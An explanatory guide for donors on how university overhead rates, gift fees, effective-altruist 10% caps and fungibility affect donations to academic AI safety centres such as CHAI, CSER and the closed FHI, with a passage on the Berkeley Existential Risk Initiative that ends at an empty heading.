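# University overhead costs and donations to academic AI safety centres

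## What are university overheads, and how much of a donation can they take?

University overhead is the part of research money that pays for the university's buildings, accounting, lawyers and administrators. It affects donors to AI safety because several of the field's oldest research groups developed inside universities, and donors to those groups make their payments to the university. Of a $100,000 donation, anywhere from about $59,000 to about $95,000 can reach the research, depending on the university and, to a surprising degree, on the terms the donor attaches.

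Three centres come up often in this discussion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its researchers study how to build AI systems that act on what people want even when nobody can fully specify it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-run prospects, including the risks from advanced AI. Oxford closed it in April 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. It studies threats that could end or cripple civilisation, including engineered pandemics and AI.

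Accountants at all three universities divide research costs into direct and indirect costs. Direct costs can be assigned to one project, such as a researcher's salary or a flight to a conference. Indirect costs, or overhead, are shared costs that no single project causes. UC Santa Cruz's *Facilities & Administrative Costs Recovery* gives a typical list. Its facilities costs are depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest, utilities, repairs and the library. Its administrative costs are general and departmental administration, student services and the office that handles research grants. Someone else has to pay any of these costs that a donor does not cover.

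### How an American university sets its rate

American universities express overhead as an indirect-cost rate, meaning indirect costs as a percentage of direct costs. Federal documents call indirect costs "facilities and administrative" (F&A) costs. According to the University of California's *Background on Rate Agreements*, each campus adds up what it spent on research in a given year, compares that total with the direct costs alone, and proposes a rate. The federal government reviews the proposal and negotiates the rate down. The agreed rate then applies to new grants and contracts for three to five years.

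The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) lists Berkeley's latest overhead rate for on-campus research as 60.5%, up from 50.4% at the start of the century. *Contracts & Grants*, a page for staff at the Lawrence Hall of Science, Berkeley's public science centre, lists the same rate for research and 40% for other sponsored activities, citing an agreement of April 2024.

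The rate is a campus average, so a group that needs little beyond desks and computers has the same rate as a chemistry laboratory, which costs far more to house. The administrative part is capped at 26 percentage points, so at least 34.5 of Berkeley's 60.5 points must be for facilities. A donor to an AI safety centre might reasonably suspect that the centre's facilities cost less than that.

Universities apply the overhead rate to only part of their direct costs, known as "modified total direct costs". Concord University's *Facilities and Administrative Cost Rates*, the federal agreement of a small university in West Virginia, shows the usual wording. The base includes salaries, benefits, materials, services, travel and the first $25,000 of each subaward (money passed on to another institution), but excludes equipment and capital spending. The standard federal definition also excludes graduate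 students' tuition, which matters for a centre with many doctoral students.

Private foundations take no part in negotiating the federal overhead rate, but the University of California asks them to pay it too, because it considers the rate close to the full cost of overheads. If a funder's policy forbids paying that rate, a campus can grant an exception before the proposal is submitted. The university "strongly discourages" exceptions and reserves them for work critical to its mission.

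Private sponsors face the federal rate, so changes in federal policy can affect them too. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, announced a 15% cap on all indirect-cost rates, and three other agencies made similar announcements. The high negotiated rates remain in place for now. Courts blocked the caps (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*), Congress wrote the existing system into several funding laws for 2026, and the government then declined to appeal in the NIH case (FABBS, 2026, *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case*). A rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 would not change how rates are negotiated, but would tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, all else being equal. The White House cannot make the rule final before mid-December,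 and Knott (2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*) expected a legal challenge when it does.

### What a rate does to $100,000

Suppose a total T has to cover the direct work D plus overhead at rate r. Then T = D + rD, which gives

D = T / (1 + r)

and overhead takes r / (1 + r) of the total.

If a university charges overhead at 10% of direct costs, a $100,000 donation leaves $90,909 for direct work. Many effective altruist funders (foundations and donors who try to do the most good per dollar) set 10% as their ceiling. The same donation leaves $64,516 at 55%, $62,305 at Berkeley's 60.5%, and $59,172 at 69%, which is near the top of the American range.

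A 55% overhead rate takes 35.5% of a donation, because the university calculates the 55% on the direct costs and not on the whole payment. A rate of 100% would take half. A donor could easily assume that a 55% rate takes 55% of the payment, and would then expect $45,000 of the $100,000 to remain, which is almost $20,000 too low.

These sums assume that every direct cost falls inside the base. If only a share b of them does, the direct work becomes T / (1 + br). For example, if a centre at Berkeley spends a fifth of its direct budget on tuition and equipment, which fall outside the base, its effective rate drops from 60.5% to 48.4%, and the same $100,000 pays for $67,385 of direct work. The headline rate is therefore an upper bound, and a project's effective rate depends on what it buys.

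### How British universities cost research

British universities calculate overheads per researcher, using a method called full economic costing. It was introduced in September 2005, according to Imperial College London's *Introduction to Costing and Pricing*. A project's full cost is its direct costs plus a fixed annual sum for each full-time researcher. Part of that sum covers estates (in effect, rent), and the rest covers services such as personnel, finance, libraries and central computing.

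The University of Cambridge's *Briefing note* gives its overhead rates for June 2019. The rates for a full-time researcher in an office were £7,251 a year for estates and £58,495 for indirect costs, regardless of seniority. The researcher in the note's worked example costs £45,000 a year, so the overhead was nearly one and a half times that. Cambridge revises its rates every February, so these figures are out of date. *Funding assurance programme*, from the British state's research funding agency, UKRI, gives more recent quartiles for the whole sector. For 2025–26, they range from £57,503 to £68,839 per researcher for indirect costs, plus £7,328 to £11,707 for space outside laboratories. Oxford uses the same national method with its own rates.

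Hardly any funders outside government and industry pay the full cost, though. Cambridge gives the example of a three-year project with one researcher, a tenth of a professor's time, and some travel and supplies. Its full economic cost is about £447,000, including £217,000 for estates and indirect costs. A state research council pays 80%, or about £358,000. The European Research Council pays direct costs plus 25%, or £287,500. A charity pays direct costs plus whatever overhead its terms allow, which for many British charities is none. Such a charity would pay £230,000 if it covered the professor's time, or £195,000, less than half the full cost, if it did not.

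Universities can accept these terms partly because the state makes up some of the difference. The government created a fund for this purpose in 2006, according to the Institute of Cancer Research in London, which put its own yearly shortfall on charity-funded research at £26 million. Research England (2026), which distributes state research money to English universities, set aside £223 million for the fund in 2026–27. It says the fund exists because charities cannot always meet the full cost of the research they support. Cambridge's share is £26.1 million, according to Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables*.

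A private donor can't count on this subsidy. UKRI's *QR charity support fund technical guide* bases each university's share on its eligible income from charities, averaged over four years and weighted upwards for London. Guidance from the Office for Students (2026), the regulator of English universities, lists open competition and external peer review among the headings of its eligibility rules. A donation agreed directly between a donor and a centre involves neither, so the university probably gets no subsidy for it and has to cover the overhead from other funds.

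When a payment to Cambridge doesn't cover the direct costs, the department has to make up the difference, and its head decides whether the application should go ahead. When a British charity does pay overhead on its standard terms, the central university keeps 80% and the department gets 20%. If the department negotiates more than the standard terms, the two split the extra evenly, which gives the department a reason to ask.

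### Gift or sponsored grant

Everything so far concerns sponsored grants, which fund a defined project with a budget and reporting duties. A gift is money for which the university owes no research deliverable. Much more of a donor's money can reach the research if it is given as a gift, because universities usually charge gifts a much smaller fee instead of the indirect-cost rate, or no fee at all.

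The donor does not get to choose the label. Under the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), staff look at the terms of a payment and ignore its name. Private foundations call nearly all their payments "grants", and the university books some of those as gifts. Three features always make a payment a sponsored award:

- it comes from the US federal government;
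- it involves testing the funder's proprietary materials or software;
- the funder gets intellectual property rights, or directs how the university publishes or manages the results.

If none of these is present, staff weigh less decisive signs. A precise scope of work, a detailed technical report, a line-by-line account of spending, a fixed period and a duty to return unspent money all suggest a sponsored award. Charitable intent, no substantial benefit to the funder and an irrevocable payment suggest a gift. A donor can ask for a general progress report without changing the classification, and can also name the purpose of the money, which makes it a restricted gift. A refusal to pay overhead doesn't affect the classification, and the policy forbids staff to call something a gift merely to avoid indirect costs.

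Berkeley then takes its fee. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006, revised 2021) sets this at 10.5% for research gifts, which support the research of particular faculty members or programmes, and 5% for most other gifts. Money for CHAI's research would presumably be charged 10.5%. The policy was due for review in June 2025, so donors should check that these rates still apply.

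Both fees are percentages of the whole gift, so the formula for sponsored grants does not apply. A 10.5% fee on a $100,000 gift leaves $89,500, the same as an indirect-cost rate of 11.7% would.

| How $100,000 reaches Berkeley | Charge | Left for direct work |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored grant at the full research rate | 60.5% of direct costs | $62,305 |
| Sponsored grant, if Berkeley accepts a 10% cap | 10% of direct costs | $90,909 |
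| Research gift | 10.5% of the gift | $89,500 |
| Other gift | 5% of the gift | $95,000 |

A research gift therefore leaves the centre slightly less than a grant under a 10% cap, but the table overstates the loss. Of the $10,500 fee, $7,500 goes to the unit that administers the gift, which should spend it on the cost of that work. Central research offices get $2,000, and the remaining $1,000 goes into campus funds for future research. If the centre or its home department administers the gift, only $3,000 goes to the rest of the campus.

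The 5% fee pays for fundraising, and Berkeley splits it evenly between the chancellor and the dean or vice chancellor whose unit benefits. Unlike the written rules for research gifts, the fee is negotiable. If a donor refuses to pay it and the gift is strategically important, the dean can give up one half and cover the chancellor's half from other money. The donor's full $100,000 then goes to its intended purpose, but the dean's fundraising budget gets $2,500 less.

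A sponsored grant at the full rate loses about $27,000 more to overhead than a research gift. If a private donor has no interest in patents or software testing, which of the two a donation counts as depends mostly on whether the donor requires line-item accounts, an end date, or the return of unspent money. Some donors will think that control is worth the extra overhead. Others may have copied the clauses from a template without knowing that they increase it.

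A donor can't infer Cambridge's or Oxford's fees from Berkeley's. Cambridge's briefing note covers prices for research grants but not gifts, so a donor to CSER needs to ask the university whether it will book the money as a gift and, if so, how much it will deduct. The same questions apply to donations to any Oxford group except FHI, which can no longer accept them.

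## Why do effective altruist funders cap university overhead at 10%?

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* lets universities charge at most 10% of direct costs for overhead. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large funder of AI safety research. It defines indirect costs as general running expenses that aren't allocated to or identified with a specific project. The limit applies to universities and community colleges, and the policy sets no figure for other grantees.

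The policy includes a sample calculation to prevent a common mistake, which is to calculate the 10% from the total request rather than from the costs before overhead. A university that requests $110, including $10 of overhead, is exactly at the limit, because $10 is 10% of the remaining $100. If it requests $100, including $10 of overhead, it is over the limit, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90.

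The university also can't charge overhead on money it passes to subgrantees or subcontractors. If a centre has a direct budget of $1 million and sends $400,000 of it to collaborators elsewhere, its university can charge $60,000 instead of $100,000. Federal rules let a university charge overhead on the first $50,000 of each subaward ($25,000 until October 2024). Coefficient Giving's rule about subgrantees seems fairly new. The April 2024 version of Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* had the same cap and example but no rule about subgrantees.

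### Other funders with the same figure

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends global health programmes, sets the same limit for universities in its *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023). Giving What We Can, which runs a platform for public donations to selected organisations, applies the 10% limit to all partners, not only universities, when the money is for one particular project. Its *Policy on indirect costs* (2022) sets no overhead limit on money for an organisation's whole operations, and covers only partners that joined after October 2022.

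Two grant programmes also adopted the 10% figure. The Future Fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in November 2022, copied Open Philanthropy's rule, including its restriction to colleges and universities. OpenAI used the figure for a research programme whose template agreement dates from 2023. This was probably Superalignment Fast Grants, which OpenAI announced that December to fund research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

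OpenAI expected its payments to universities to count as gifts in most cases, but Berkeley charges a 10.5% fee on research gifts. That fee equals 11.7% of direct costs, so a funder that caps overhead at 10% has to decide whether the fee counts.

A 10% cap is common among foundations, and effective altruists did not invent it. It is one of the most common rates in *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023), a list Carnegie Mellon University keeps for its staff. The Gates Foundation allows American universities at most 10%. About two dozen foundations on the list pay no overhead, while the MacArthur Foundation pays up to 29%.

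The Hewlett Foundation's *Policy on Indirect Costs for Project or Program Grants* (2019) includes an argument against caps of this kind. Grantees who expect funders to refuse overhead submit unrealistically low estimates, and funders who accept those estimates leave grantees without enough money to operate. Hewlett calls this the "non-profit starvation cycle" and sets no fixed rate for American nonprofits. For universities, however, it presumes a rate of 10% of the whole grant, which equals 11.1% of direct costs. A university can get more if it can trace the extra cost to the project.

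### The case for a published limit

None of the effective altruist funders explains the 10% in its policy. Supporters of the cap usually defend it as a bargaining tool. A university charges its standard rate unless its rules allow an exception, and a researcher applying for a grant has little power to change that. But the rules often allow an exception for a funder with a written limit, so a funder that publishes one spares its grantees from having to negotiate. In 2022 the University of British Columbia accepted a lower rate if the funder's application form stated it for all applicants, and Stanford kept a list of approved waivers. The University of California can make similar exceptions.

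This would also explain why most of these policies apply specifically to universities. A small nonprofit has no standing overhead rate for the funder to override, so the two can negotiate the budget directly.

Supporters also say that donors who chose a centre for its work on AI risk don't particularly want to pay for the library or student services. Universities do plenty of good, but these donors doubt that an extra dollar of general university spending does as much good as a dollar spent on the research they chose.

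In 2022, a group preparing a proposal from UC Berkeley asked the Future Fund for the FTX Foundation's full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas, because Berkeley's research administrators needed them. The question wasn't about overhead, but it shows that the researchers could not submit a budget with 10% overhead until the university's administrators knew who the funder was.

### Who pays the rest

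The university still incurs overhead costs above the 10% cap. On a $110,000 grant with $100,000 of direct costs, Berkeley gets $10,000 for overhead, which is $50,500 less than the $60,500 its full rate would bring in. The actual shortfall may be smaller, since a group of theorists needs no laboratories. But even if the centre used no facilities, administration at 26% of direct costs would come to $26,000, which is $16,000 more than the funder pays for overhead.

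The university has to find that money in its other income. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, a brief from an American teachers' union, says universities agree to this because they want access to prestigious research, worry about losing grants and staff to rivals that accept less, and see research as part of their mission. Smaller colleges without large endowments have less to draw on. Some states also restrict which income universities can use. South Dakota, for example, does not let its universities use state funds or tuition income for indirect costs.

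Whether this should bother a donor depends on what the university would otherwise have done with the money. The cap is good overall if the money would have gone on something the donor thinks trivial, but if it would have paid for a post in another department, that department has borne part of the cost of the AI safety research.

A centre can also recover some of the missing overhead by moving it into the direct budget. This is legitimate because Coefficient Giving counts a cost as indirect only if nobody has tied it to a specific project. If a centre hires an operations manager for the funded work, the salary is a direct cost. NEA lists this kind of reallocation as one way universities can prepare for lower rates. Some funders invite it. According to CMU, the Grable Foundation pays no percentage for overhead but will consider administrative costs that an applicant justifies in the budget.

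The published rate then understates the true one. If $15,000 of the $100,000 direct budget goes to administration, the published rate is still 10%, but only $85,000 pays for research. Administration and overhead together come to $25,000, or 29% of that. A donor comparing two centres would learn more from their budgets than from their overhead rates. Listing administration as a direct cost does benefit the donor, who can see what the $15,000 buys and pays for this centre's needs instead of a campus average.

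Some universities may refuse a grant that caps overhead at 10%. NIH (2025), in the notice announcing its own 15% cap, cited an analysis of 72 universities, of which 67 would accept research grants with no overhead. Harvard required 15% and the California Institute of Technology 20%. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Michigan and the University of Alabama at Birmingham refused anything below their federal rates. A 10% cap would therefore rule out only five of the 72, but an AI safety funder might well want to support someone at Harvard or MIT.

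The same figures suggest that most universities would accept even less than 10%. A funder would gain little by pushing for a lower rate, since cutting overhead from 10% to zero frees at most $9,091 of a $100,000 grant, all of it at the university's expense.

The bargaining argument hardly applies to someone who gives $5,000, because universities make exceptions for funders with a written policy that covers every applicant, and a private person rarely has one. But an individual's donation will often qualify as a gift and so avoid the full rate. A small donor can also give through an organisation that has a cap, if the centre is one of its partners, or through a charity that supports university groups from outside the university, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

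### Nonprofits have overhead too

An independent nonprofit has indirect costs even if it quotes no rate, so a donor who chooses one to avoid a university's 55% will still pay for overhead. The Hewlett Foundation counts rent, utilities, computers, accounting, personnel and legal work as indirect costs, and a nonprofit has to buy all of these for itself from the same donations that pay its researchers. If it spends $1 million a year and $250,000 of that goes on indirect costs, its indirect-cost rate is 33% ($250,000 divided by the remaining $750,000).

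For a fair comparison, let r be the university's rate and s the nonprofit's. A dollar buys 1 / (1 + r) of direct work at the university and 1 / (1 + s) at the nonprofit. The two donations do equal good when each dollar of direct work at the university is worth

(1 + r) / (1 + s)

times as much as a dollar of direct work at the nonprofit. At a university rate of 55%, against work with no overhead, this break-even figure is 1.55. The university's work has to be 55% more valuable per dollar to make up for what overhead takes.

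| University's rate | Break-even against work with no overhead | Break-even against a nonprofit at 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 55% | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| 60.5% | 1.61 | 1.20 |

Work with no overhead is rare, so the right-hand column is usually more realistic, although its 33% is only an illustration. Compared with a nonprofit at that rate, a university that charges 55% needs a 16% advantage. Hardly anyone can judge the value of research that precisely, so overhead alone shouldn't settle the choice. Under a 10% cap, the university is the better choice even if its work is somewhat less valuable per dollar, because somebody else pays part of its costs.

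### Washington's attempt to do the same

In February 2025, NIH announced a 15% overhead cap that would have put a similar limit on government grants. It covered existing grants as well as new ones and was due to take effect three days later. In fiscal year 2023, NIH spent more than $35 billion on research grants, about $26 billion on direct costs and $9 billion on overhead. The cap would have reduced overhead on the same research to $3.9 billion.

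NIH's justification relied heavily on foundations' low rates. It listed nine foundations, including Gates, with limits of 10% to 15%, and argued that universities "readily accept" their grants. The list included no effective altruist funders, but the argument would apply equally to their 10% cap.

This argument is weak, because universities can afford to take 10% from foundations partly because the government, a much larger funder, pays close to the full cost. If the government also paid only 15%, universities would have to cover the shortfall from tuition, endowments and state funds. Duke University, whose federal rate was 61%, froze hiring and admitted fewer doctoral students when it faced the 15% cap, according to NEA. Effective altruist funders rely on the same arrangement. Their cap works because they provide a small part of university research spending, and it would stop working if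 every funder adopted it.

After the courts blocked the caps, Congress limited the agencies' power to change overhead rates. *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), from the public university association APLU, collects the wording. The funding laws for 2026 require the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and the departments of Commerce, Energy and Defense to apply negotiated rates as they did in fiscal year 2024, and forbid them to spend money on changing those rates. NIH must follow its 2017 practice. A separate defence law lets the Pentagon change its rates only after it develops an alternative with universities and other research bodies. Congress accepted, however, that the present system has "room for improvement", and asked for more transparency about what overhead pays for.

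The agencies complied. The Department of Energy dropped its caps from 23 January 2026, and NSF accepts negotiated rates again.

The dispute has since moved to the *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*, a grant rule that the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed in May 2026. The rule would favour institutions with lower overhead rates and reduce the range of costs that federal money can cover. For instance, a university could not charge publication costs to a grant unless a statute required them or the agency approved them in advance. Universities would then have to cover more costs from other income, and might be less willing to accept grants that pay only 10% overhead.

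In September Congress barred the budget office from finalising the rule. AIBS, an association of biologists, says in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the bar expires on 11 December 2026. Quinn (2026) reported in November, in *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills*, that Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, supports keeping the rule blocked. APLU noted that by August a House committee had passed bills to protect the negotiated rates at NSF, NASA and the Energy Department through 2027, but the full House had not yet voted on them.

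## Can a donor make sure that a gift reaches the centre?

A donor can oblige a university to spend a gift on a particular centre. The centre may still be no better off, because its other supporters can respond by giving less. It may also be unable to use the money, because the university controls its hiring and contracts. FHI attracted the largest donation in its faculty's history in 2018, and closed six years later without having spent much of it.

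### Restricting the gift

Both CHAI and CSER make it easy to give a restricted gift, which the university may spend only on the centre. Donors to CHAI can use the online form on its *Donate* page or post a cheque to the UC Berkeley Foundation, with the centre's name on the memo line because the foundation collects money for the whole campus. The University of Cambridge has a giving page just for CSER, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, which takes cards and direct debits and refers people planning larger gifts to a fundraiser.

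Charity law in both countries generally requires a university to honour a restriction it has accepted, but donors can rarely enforce the restriction themselves. In most American states, the attorney general is responsible for enforcing it, unless the gift agreement gives the donor a right to sue. Courts can also redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible.

Anyone giving a large sum should get a written agreement that names the centre and says what happens to the money if the centre closes. Asking for unspent money back could lead Berkeley to treat the gift as a sponsored grant. Naming a second purpose for the money, such as AI safety research elsewhere on campus, should avoid that problem.

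A donor can also restrict a gift to a subject or a post. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* describes how CSER's past and present directors helped bring in a gift from the philanthropist Carl Feinberg that endowed a professorship in global catastrophic risk. An endowed chair can outlive the centre that inspired it, but the centre can't spend the money on anything else.

### When the university loses track of the money

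A restriction on a gift works only if the university keeps accurate accounts. The best-documented failure comes from global health and involves the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which was then part of Imperial College London and helped governments treat people for parasitic worms. In July 2015, the charity evaluator GiveWell sent a grant of $333,414, made up of donations that people had designated for SCI. GiveWell's *What we've learned about SCI this year* (2016) describes what happened to the money.

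Imperial put the money in a different part of the college, and SCI didn't notice. In March 2016, GiveWell noticed that the money was missing while reading SCI's financial documents. SCI received it in April, nine months late. Two months later, Imperial had still not given SCI a substantive explanation. GiveWell was unsure whether the money would have arrived if GiveWell had not asked.

The missing grant was only about 2% of the $15.8 million SCI had available that spring, which may be why nobody noticed. SCI's own finances were also in poor order. In the same period, it left $1.5 million of British government aid out of a forecast, an error more than four times the size of Imperial's, which led GiveWell to overestimate how much more money SCI could use.

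GiveWell caught the mistake because it had access to the accounts. A private donor can't see them, but can email the centre a month or two after giving to ask whether the money has arrived.

Being part of a university may also protect donors. Universities have auditors, finance staff and purchasing rules that a small nonprofit may lack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent AI safety group in Berkeley, suffered a major theft by a former employee in 2009, although it apparently recovered the money. FHI had no publicly known loss of that kind in its first eleven years. This comparison is weak evidence, because outsiders mostly hear about financial trouble at organisations they already know well. Still, Imperial's mistake left the money inside the college, where it was easier to find than stolen money would have been.

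### Why the centre may gain less than the gift

A gift restricted to one purpose may let the university spend elsewhere money it would otherwise have spent on that purpose, which then gains less than the gift, or nothing. This problem, called fungibility, can occur even if the university follows the restriction exactly.

Suppose a centre has a budget of $2 million a year. The university contributes $300,000 from its general funds, a large foundation gives $1.2 million, and other donors give $500,000. A new donor then gives $100,000 restricted to the centre, and the university charges no gift fee. The university spends the whole gift on the centre but cuts its own contribution from $300,000 to $240,000. The centre's budget rises by only $40,000, to $2,040,000, and the university has $60,000 more to spend elsewhere.

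In general, if other supporters withdraw a share f of a gift G, the centre gains

(1 − f) × G

The foundation could respond in the same way:

| Response to a $100,000 gift | Centre gains | What the freed money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts anything | $100,000 | Nothing is freed |
| University cuts $60,000 | $40,000 | Other university spending |
| Foundation cuts $60,000 | $40,000 | The foundation's other grants |
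| Foundation cuts $100,000 | $0 | The foundation's other grants |

A cut in the university's funding for the centre is usually worse for the donor than an equal cut in the foundation's. If the foundation also funds AI safety, it will probably spend the money it saves on work the donor values, while the university might spend its savings on anything.

But a university can withdraw only the money it gives a centre, so a donor can limit the risk by asking how much the centre gets from general funds and whether the university will maintain that support. The amount can change a lot over a centre's life. FHI got about 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 through the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university, and later depended mainly on Open Philanthropy.

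CHAI has also had a dominant funder. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. A grant of that length makes displacement less likely until renewal, when the funder may look at how much the centre has raised elsewhere. The amount can still change before then, as it did when Open Philanthropy revised it in April 2024.

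A gift sometimes brings in money from another funder. By 2018, Open Philanthropy was limiting its support for some charities to half of what they needed. Some of those charities argued that this amounted to matching each dollar from other donors. If they were right, f in the formula would be −1, and a $100,000 gift would bring the centre $200,000.

### When the centre can't spend what it has

FHI had ample funding but could not spend much of it. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024), reports that Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. But Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the £13.3 million remained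 unspent.

FHI was badly placed to survive a freeze because it employed people on two- or three-year contracts. As researchers left, it could replace them only when the faculty agreed to an exception. By June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) by the journalist Tom Ough. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

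Even a grant that everyone had approved could be delayed. FHI staff once counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the day they could start spending it. In another case, Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to expand it worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

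A small donor might not have known any of this. FHI still had a donation page in late 2021, more than a year into the freeze, and it apparently couldn't share its finances with prospective donors.

#### Who was to blame

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its faculty for its closure. Its closing statement refers to "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

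Oxford has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision was "difficult". Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

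Some outsiders suspected that a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996 had caused the closure. He published the email and apologised for it in January 2023. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. He says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public.

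FHI's growth is a better explanation. It became larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty's administrators had to process FHI's contracts, visas and expenses, although many of the faculty's philosophers did not much value its work. FHI's researchers wanted ideas that could improve the world, while the faculty judged work by papers in prestigious journals.

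FHI also made itself hard to work with. Ough reports that staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. The faculty once had to pay the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI before he moved to CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". According to one insider, a monthly meeting with the faculty's head of administration had once been enough to get nearly everything approved.

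Two of FHI's leaders accept part of this. Sandberg says the institute did not invest enough in university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and in his resignation letter criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

Outsiders can't divide the blame precisely, because nearly all the detailed testimony comes from people who worked at FHI, and the faculty's chair declined to talk to Ough. On either account, the trouble lay between the centre and its department, and extra money could not fix it. Pressure from a funder didn't help either. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this went down badly.

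#### Posts that need all their money in advance

A centre on good terms with its university can still have trouble spending small gifts. In 2018 the Global Priorities Institute, another research group in Oxford's philosophy faculty, reportedly had to raise the full cost of each four- or five-year post before hiring anyone. If a researcher costs £80,000 a year, a five-year post requires £400,000 upfront, and a £50,000 gift would go unspent until other donors gave the remaining £350,000.

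Such a rule also makes a centre look richer than it is. The £400,000 appears as a large reserve, but the centre has already promised all of it to one person.

This kind of funding helped CSER in its last search for a director. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant from the institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The grant let CSER fund a full five-year post for Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023. According to the grant summary, CSER could not have recruited a director without this support. Cambridge may not have the same rule as Oxford, but a candidate for a senior job will want some assurance about funding for the later years anyway.

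### Paying for the work from outside the university

Donors who don't want to pay the university can give to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch founded in 2017. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) records an early grant of $14,838 to BERI and explains that independence would let it help several organisations and move faster than a university could.

A donor can give money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and a research group tells BERI what it needs. BERI then buys the service or employs the person itself, at no charge to the group. The money never enters the university's accounts, so the university's overhead charges and purchasing rules don't apply. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* describes a $705,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, part of which paid for machine learning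 researchers whom BERI had hired to work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

Donors can use both routes at once. In December 2020, CHAI announced $799,000 in funding through the UC Berkeley Foundation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival (CHAI, 2020). The same fund gave BERI another $247,000 for its work with CHAI. The split makes sense if the university is better placed to pay for students and academic posts, and BERI for things that a university buys slowly.

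The case for BERI is that university groups have a close connection to mainstream academic research, which independent nonprofits find hard to get, but their administration is slow. BERI lets a donor pay to reduce the delays without giving up that connection.

By the start of 2022, BERI was working with 14 university groups, including some at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. That January, it surveyed 58 people it had helped, 47 of them during 2021, and got 28 replies. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have taken more time or effort.

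These figures probably overstate how much projects depended on BERI. Fewer than half of the people surveyed replied, and those who did were judging a free service that they presumably wanted to keep. The averages also count every respondent equally, however many projects each had. But even if the true share of projects that depended on BERI were half as large, it would be about one in six, which is a lot for an organisation that mostly does administrative work for others.

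#### Restricting a gift to one of BERI's groups

Fungibility applies to BERI too, and probably more strongly. Suppose BERI plans to spend $50,000 of its unrestricted money on one group, and a donor gives $5,000 for that group alone. BERI can spend the $5,000 as instructed and cut its unrestricted spending on the group to $45,000. The group still gets $50,000, and the other groups share the $5,000 this frees. A small donor's restriction might have almost no effect.

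The restriction matters only when restricted gifts for a group exceed what BERI would have spent on it anyway. In this example, a $70,000 gift would raise the group's total by at least $20,000. Someone with $5,000 who trusts BERI's judgement may as well give without a restriction. Someone who cares only about CHAI has a better reason to give through Berkeley, as long as the university and CHAI's large funders don't cut their own support in response.

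BERI also depends on a few large funders. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. If either funder gives BERI only what it still needs after other donations, a small gift to BERI could free that funder's money for other grants.

#### What BERI does now

BERI still does this work in 2026. It says its main activity is helping university groups that work on existential risk do things that are "difficult or impossible" through university administration. According to its website, it has supported more than 105 research groups and projects, including AI alignment labs, fellowship programmes and policy initiatives. That seems to be a running total since 2017, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 14 partners.

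BERI can pay a software engineer or book a venue, but it can't overrule a university, create an academic post, admit a doctoral student or lift a hiring freeze. FHI closed even though it had help from BERI.

### Leaving the university

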